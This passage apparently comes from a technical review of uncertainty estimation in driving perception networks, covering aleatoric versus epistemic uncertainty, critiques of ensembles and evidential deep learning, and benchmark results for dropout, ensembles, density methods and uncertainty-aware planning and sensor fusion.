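The proof uses two kinds of input, A and B. Each label for A is a separate fair coin flip. A single hidden coin flip decides whether the labels for B are all 0 or all 1. The training data contain only A, and the network has to predict a label for B.

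The best prediction it can make is fifty-fifty. Anyone who knew the result of the hidden flip would have no doubt, so the aleatoric part is zero and mutual information is 0.69. One example of B would reduce mutual information to zero, but a million more examples of A would leave it unchanged because they contain no information about the hidden flip. All of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic according to the measure, even though none of it fits the definition.

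Young's solution is to divide uncertainty into three parts:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows the hidden facts
- epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove
- epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove

Suppose a region marks closed lanes with a symbol that appears nowhere in a carmaker's recordings. The carmaker's model can learn what the symbol means from a few labelled images from that region, but not from ten million more images from the usual routes.

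The result also applies to cases that are rare but not absent. Suppose the symbol appears in one of every ten million images and 10% of its labels are wrong. By Young's formula, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains, on average, after 7.8 million ordinary images. If engineers collect ten images of the symbol, the uncertainty falls from 0.37 to at most 0.006. The number of ordinary images needed grows in proportion to how rare the case is.

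Kendall and Gal were partly aware of this. The caption to their results says that enough training data can explain epistemic uncertainty away, "but not for out-of-distribution data". In their CamVid results, training on more street scenes did not reduce uncertainty about rooms, which fits Young's argument. Their depth results don't fit it, because training on more Make3D photographs cut epistemic variance indoors from 15.0 to 4.87. Young's coin example is designed so that learning about some coins does not help with others, but different kinds of real images share edges, surfaces and perspective, so learning about one kind often helps with another.

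One could reply that "reducible" has always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily from the same source. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but points out that engineers often act on the stricter meaning, for example when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. A high epistemic score is therefore not enough reason for a carmaker to drive more of the same routes.

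### Does disagreement depend on how engineers train the networks?

Young also argues that disagreement within an ensemble reflects training choices rather than true epistemic uncertainty, and gives two theorems, each for a different situation.

In one case, training has a single best solution and every network reaches it. In a noisy version of the coin example, that solution is to predict fifty-fifty for B. The networks' disagreement is then zero, even though they have no information about B. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. The true value was 0.368, but disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

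This theorem is about networks trained on many versions of a problem, including questions about B. A driving network is normally trained on one dataset, and if that dataset has no cranes, the members of an ensemble can disagree about them.

The other theorem is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples, so that many solutions fit the data perfectly. Each model keeps whatever part of its random starting weights the data did not constrain. For a new input x, the variance between the models is

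ensemble variance = α² × ‖Px‖²

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the training data. If engineers double α, the variance quadruples, although nobody has learned or forgotten anything. The true epistemic variance has the same form, with α replaced by τ, the spread of plausible weights before seeing any data. The estimate is right only if α happens to equal τ.

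Changing α multiplies every variance by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the inputs. Since ‖Px‖² is a measure of unfamiliarity, an ensemble in this setting would rank inputs perfectly by unfamiliarity, but the scale of its variances would be arbitrary. The arbitrary scale would not affect its AUROC, but a carmaker couldn't interpret the variance directly or keep the same braking threshold after changing the training recipe.

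Deployed networks also differ from the linear model because they are nonlinear, and engineers often stop training early or start from pretrained weights. If every linear model in Young's theorem started from the same weights, their disagreement would be zero. The street-scene ensemble of Kahl and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, yet its disagreement still detected unfamiliar images well. Other sources of randomness, such as the order of the training images, must therefore matter too. Young says that practical ensembles fall between the two theorems, and Young's experiments use only small or linear models. The theorems are a good reason to distrust the size of an ensemble's disagreement, but they don't show that ranking inputs by disagreement is useless.

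### The objection to evidential learning

The case against evidential deep learning is stronger, because it concerns what the training loss rewards. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) first defines a faithful estimate. If we collected many training sets of the same size and trained an ordinary network on each, the spread of the networks' predictions would show how much the answer depends on which data we happened to collect. An evidential network should output roughly that spread.

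They prove that the usual losses don't lead to it. Some losses score only the average prediction, so the Dirichlet parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) get the same score, and training doesn't favor little evidence over a lot.

Other losses, including the one Sensoy and colleagues use, average the error over the whole Dirichlet distribution, which favors certainty. In the two-class example, the variance of each probability is part of the loss, and it falls from 0.083 with parameters (1, 1) to 0.0025 with (50, 50). Without a penalty, the network lowers its loss by outputting ever more evidence, however few examples it was trained on.

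The penalty on evidence prevents this, but engineers choose its strength. Jürgens and colleagues describe it as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. In their simulations, they retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets to find the correct spread. The spread from the evidential networks was substantially different, especially where there were no training data, and changing the penalty's strength did not fix this.

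In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) calculate the distribution that an ideal network would learn under a family of common evidential losses. This distribution does not depend on the number of training examples. With a uniform starting distribution and a penalty weight of 0.01, the formula gives 100 units of evidence for every input, whether the training set has a thousand images or a billion. The result extends earlier work by Bengs and colleagues, who showed that the epistemic estimate does not vanish even with unlimited data.

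Evidential networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs, since that only requires ranking them as more uncertain than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that the methods are essentially out-of-distribution detectors, with the weaknesses of such detectors. They propose training several networks on resampled data, then training one evidential network to imitate the spread of their predictions. This links the uncertainty estimate back to what the data leave undecided, but it also requires much of the extra training computation that evidential learning was meant to avoid.

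*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) and *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) both cite these criticisms and develop new versions of the approach. A new version would answer the objection if its uncertainty shrank at the right rate as the training set grew. A high AUROC cannot show that this happens.

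## How well do the methods work on current driving perception?

Estimating uncertainty has become much faster since 2017. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process an image once, so 50 passes with dropout took about 7.5 seconds. In August 2026, Landgraf and colleagues published timings for a network built on SAM2, a foundation model for segmentation (a general-purpose network pretrained on a very large collection of images). One pass took 59 milliseconds and ten passes with dropout took 656. A car travelling at 74 mph covers about 22 metres during those ten passes and about 250 metres in 7.5 seconds.

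Most of the improvement comes from using ten passes instead of 50. The newer times were also measured on an A100, a data-centre processor, so a car's computer might take longer. Ten passes through the whole network would take about 590 milliseconds, so the researchers probably reran all of it each time. If the network uses dropout only near its output, rerunning just that part would be much faster.

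### Calibration changes with the weather

Landgraf and colleagues trained their models on the Cityscapes street photographs and tested them on clear images and on copies with severe synthetic rain or fog. Besides dropout, they tried a sub-ensemble, an evidential network and test-time augmentation, which runs one network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image and averages the predictions.

In the test of whether uncertainty identifies errors, a pixel counted as uncertain if its entropy was above the median for its image. This labels half the pixels in every image as uncertain, so random scores would flag about 50% of the errors.

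| Method | Time (ms) | ECE, clear | ECE, rain | ECE, fog | Errors flagged, clear | Errors flagged, rain | Errors flagged, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 59 | 0.95% | 5.09% | 3.09% | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 | 1.76% | 0.84% | 7.46% | 81% | 84% | 77% |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 656 | 1.30% | 5.33% | 5.67% | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| Sub-ensemble, ten decoders | 315 | 0.65% | 7.07% | 4.82% | 92% | 83% | 89% |
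| Evidential | 73 | 4.97% | 12.24% | 14.26% | 51% | 75% | 67% |

MC dropout took eleven times as long as a single pass and had worse calibration in clear weather, fog and rain. In clear weather it flagged only four percentage points more of the errors than a single pass did. The sub-ensemble flagged the most errors in clear weather and fog, but its ECE was the lowest of the five methods in clear weather and the second highest in rain. Test-time augmentation had by far the lowest ECE in rain, but in fog its ECE was more than twice that of a single pass.

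In clear weather, the evidential network's uncertainty was no better than chance at finding errors. This result covers only one design, which had separate outputs for the labels and the evidence because a single shared output made segmentation much less accurate. The researchers also scored every method by entropy, so the result doesn't show how well the evidential score u would have performed.

A low ECE can hide dangerous mistakes, because road, sky and buildings fill most of a street photograph. If pedestrians covered 1% of the pixels and the network's confidence in them was 30 percentage points too high, this error would add at most 0.3 percentage points to the ECE.

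Because this entropy measures total uncertainty, the study shows which methods find mistakes, but not whether any of them separates noise from ignorance.

### Do several passes beat one?

Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) also found in *Torch-Uncertainty* that averaging can worsen calibration. They tested a UNet, an older segmentation design, on the street-scene dataset MUAD. A deep ensemble of four networks segmented the images more accurately than a single network, but its ECE was 1.58%, compared with 0.51% for the single network. MC dropout was less accurate than the single network and had an ECE of 1.52%.

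They attribute the ensemble's poor calibration to data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Augmentation had probably already made each network less confident. Averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence further, which helps overconfident networks but makes well-calibrated ones underconfident.

Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, searched more widely for conditions in which sampling helps. They used Mask2Former, a widely used segmentation network, with three backbones (a backbone is the part that extracts features from the image). They trained it on Cityscapes or on simulated street scenes and tried 39 configurations, including MC dropout, test-time augmentation and predictions from earlier video frames, separately and together.

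No pairing of dataset and backbone gave a repeatable improvement over a single pass. Results ranged from an improvement of around 75% over a single pass to calibration about 100% worse. Calibration was worst in panoptic segmentation, where the network must also distinguish individual objects of the same class. Combining methods improved calibration in ordinary segmentation, but elsewhere the results usually fell between those of the separate methods. Smith and Ferrie suggest starting with a single pass when mistakes are not critical.

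Their study did not include deep ensembles of separately trained networks. For detecting failures, it used the best of several uncertainty measures in each case instead of comparing aleatoric measures with epistemic ones. Like the study by Landgraf and colleagues, it doesn't test how well the methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner tested how well methods detect unfamiliar objects on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled laser scans of streets. They trained on 19 classes and used a left-out class of uncommon things, such as trash bins, placards and animals, as the unfamiliar objects. Every method used the same underlying network design.

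| Method and score | AUROC | False alarms when detecting 95% of unfamiliar pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, highest class probability | 0.704 | 76% |
| MC dropout, total entropy | 0.736 | 76% |
| Deep ensemble, total entropy | 0.730 | 76% |
| Gaussian mixture classifier, entropy | 0.876 | 49% |
| Sampled Gaussian mixtures, epistemic score | 0.911 | 40% |

Their own method, the last in the table, did best. Most of its lead in AUROC came from replacing the ensemble with a single mixture classifier, which raised AUROC by 0.146 using ordinary entropy. Sampling the mixtures to get an epistemic score added another 0.035. The epistemic score mattered more for average precision, which summarises how many of the flagged pixels really are unfamiliar. Average precision rose from 16% for the ensemble to 26% for the plain mixture and 38% for the sampled one.

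The comparison may also understate how well ensembles can perform, because it used their total entropy instead of mutual information, which did well in the street-scene test by Kahl and colleagues.

Even the best method would cause many false alarms. Each scan has 65,536 pixels, some empty, so a false-alarm rate of 40% could cause up to 26,000 false alarms per scan. Software could ignore alarms that are isolated or that disappear in the next scan. But some false alarms were on fences, poles and cyclists that the network had misclassified, and these would remain.

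Heidrich and colleagues tested their density method on sensor faults instead of unfamiliar objects. They corrupted copies of driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset in five ways, including fog, snow and missing cameras, at three levels of severity. They then averaged the uncertainty over each scene.

Feature density had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.63 for MC dropout. It was also nearly as fast as the unmodified network, taking 0.45 seconds per scene compared with 0.42. The ensemble took 2.11 seconds and used five times as much memory.

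The entropy of a single network scored 0.54, close to chance. Fog and snow obscure what is in front of the car, so a good aleatoric estimate should have risen. But the network had trained only on uncorrupted scenes, and Mukhoti and colleagues warn that aleatoric estimates are meaningful only for inputs similar to the training data. Averaging over 640,000 cubes, many of them empty, may also have hidden some of the change.

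When the researchers corrupted only the front camera, the density method's AUROC fell to 0.58, against 0.55 for the ensemble. The density method could detect that a whole scene was abnormal but could barely locate the affected region. A single strange vehicle would affect an even smaller part of the scene. Heidrich and colleagues show a construction site where rare signs and traffic cones received high uncertainty, but this is only one example. They had no driving dataset that labels unfamiliar objects cube by cube.

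A detector can do fairly well without an epistemic estimate. On MUAD, a single network without one had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.832 for MC dropout and 0.840 for an ensemble of four. The plain mixture classifier on SemanticKITTI did not use an epistemic estimate either.

Engineers can also train a detector directly on a separate collection of odd objects, a technique called outlier exposure. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner point out that such collections are hard to obtain for LiDAR, and that the detector may miss objects unlike those in the collection.

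Smith and Ferrie found that using earlier video frames could greatly improve the detection of unfamiliar objects. The network compares its current prediction with its predictions from previous frames, so an object that suddenly appears makes the predictions differ. However, the objects in their test were missing from the earlier frames, which made them unusually easy to detect. On a real road, an unfamiliar object such as a crane would normally be visible for many frames as the car approached.

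### Why larger networks may disagree less

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) found that disagreement can shrink as networks get wider, which would make estimates of epistemic uncertainty based on that disagreement too low. The explanation starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

Suppose separately trained networks give an object different probabilities of being a vehicle, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If each member of a larger ensemble averages nine independent networks, the standard deviation between members is only 0.30 / √9, or 0.10. It approaches zero as each member averages more networks, even though nobody has collected more data. The networks within each member still disagree, but comparing the members' averages no longer shows it.

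Kirsch divided 24 networks, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell, and they slowly became worse at detecting unfamiliar images of house numbers.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally, because each layer adds up the outputs of many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced their disagreement on both digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. AUROC improved slightly, so the smaller disagreement values still separated clothing from digits. If the same happened in a car, an uncertainty threshold for braking chosen for a small network could be too high for a wider one, and the car could fail to brake for unfamiliar objects.

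Disagreement fell in these experiments, but they don't establish why, and Kirsch acknowledges other possible explanations. One theory of infinitely wide networks predicts that training leads to the same function from every random starting point, though Kirsch calls the theory's connection to these results speculative. But in Young's linear models, the disagreement remains.

The proposed remedy is to extract several smaller models from one large network. For the digit networks, Kirsch trained ten masks, each keeping some of the weights and ignoring the rest. The training rewarded masks that classified the digits well and differed from each other. The ten resulting models recovered most of the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble. But they were worse than the original network at detecting unfamiliar images when Kirsch used total entropy to do so.

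For larger networks pretrained on ImageNet, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks normally average their features over the whole image before classifying it. Removing that step gives separate predictions for different parts of the image, and Kirsch used their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising". With ResNets, a common family of vision networks, the method was better at identifying images to reject but worse calibrated. The method would not transfer directly to segmentation, where a network already makes a separate prediction for every pixel and neighbouring pixels can correctly have different labels.

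Lafage and colleagues later tested an ensemble of three vision transformers, a newer type of network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The ensemble had a higher average AUROC than a single transformer, at 0.921 versus 0.908 for very different images and 0.788 versus 0.780 for similar ones. These small gains are compatible with Kirsch's hypothesis, but the experiment didn't test it, because the researchers did not vary the networks' width or report how much their predictions differed.

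Landgraf and colleagues used the smallest version of SAM2 for their main results and report that the trends also held for larger versions. This is some evidence about the effect of model size in driving perception, but only for total uncertainty.

### Using uncertainty in planning and sensor fusion

McAllister and colleagues wanted perception to pass its uncertainty to the rest of the car's software. SUPER-AD, a camera-only driving system that Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, describe, does this with aleatoric uncertainty. Its network draws a map of the road from above, using Kendall and Gal's method of adding noise to the class scores. For each pixel, it calculates the probability p that a car can drive there, and then a safety score:

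safety = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H

where H is the entropy of p, scaled so that its maximum is 1. If p is 0.99, the score is 0.95, but if p is 0.80, the score is only 0.58. The planner rates each candidate path by its lowest score, so one doubtful patch lowers the rating of the whole path. Since H depends only on p, the formula never changes which of two pixels looks safer. It only makes the planner treat doubtful pixels as much less attractive than nearly certain ones.

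The NAVSIM benchmark scores planned paths for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, using recorded scenes in which other road users do not react to the car. On difficult scenes from this benchmark, SUPER-AD scored 59.70 without the map, 66.55 with the map and 69.19 when the planner also used the uncertainty. Most of the improvement came from the map. Uncertainty added 2.6 points, or 2.0 when the planners with and without it both had a rule that encourages the car to follow its lane.

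*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses an aleatoric type of uncertainty estimate to combine camera and LiDAR data. During training, the software adds simulated damage, such as mud on the lens or a blocked section of the laser scan, and records its location. The network learns to output a higher variance in the damaged areas. For most outputs, the target variance for a completely destroyed pixel is about 20 times that of a clean one.

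The system then gives less weight to features from high-variance areas and relies more on the sensor with more reliable areas. If mud covers part of the camera image, the system can still use the rest of the image.

The researchers compared it in the CARLA driving simulator with TransFuser, an established system that combines the same two sensors. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty.

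| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | Variance-guided fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The scores had standard deviations of about 5 to 7 points over three runs, so the size of each gain is uncertain. The system took 34 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for nearly 30 frames a second.

The tests used new routes and sometimes more severe damage, but the same 13 types of fault as in training. The variance is therefore closer to a learned damage detector than to a general measure of noise. In tests at high severity, 12 of the 13 faults raised the variance to at least 3.2 times its normal level, but the other, a change in the camera's colours, raised it to only 1.1 times. Tao and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a real vehicle.

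Neither planner estimates epistemic uncertainty, so neither can respond differently to glare than to an unfamiliar vehicle. Their results support passing uncertainty to later components, but don't show that separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps a car drive.

Engineers often divide a network's raw scores by a fixed number, called a temperature, to make its probabilities less extreme. Heidrich and colleagues instead adjust the temperature for each scene according to feature density, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On corrupted scenes, this reduced ECE from 3.5% to 1.7%. An ensemble with a fixed temperature achieved 1.9% but took almost five times as long to run.

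An epistemic estimate can also help during training. *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair, 2026) calculates one from the local geometry of laser scans, such as how flat or vertical a surface is, and uses it as an extra input or to weight individual points in the loss. On scans from aircraft and mapping vehicles, this improved segmentation and let a small network recognise rare classes that it had never predicted before. The small network already receives the geometric features used to calculate the estimate, so the extra input may help by presenting those features in a more useful form, not by identifying what is unfamiliar.
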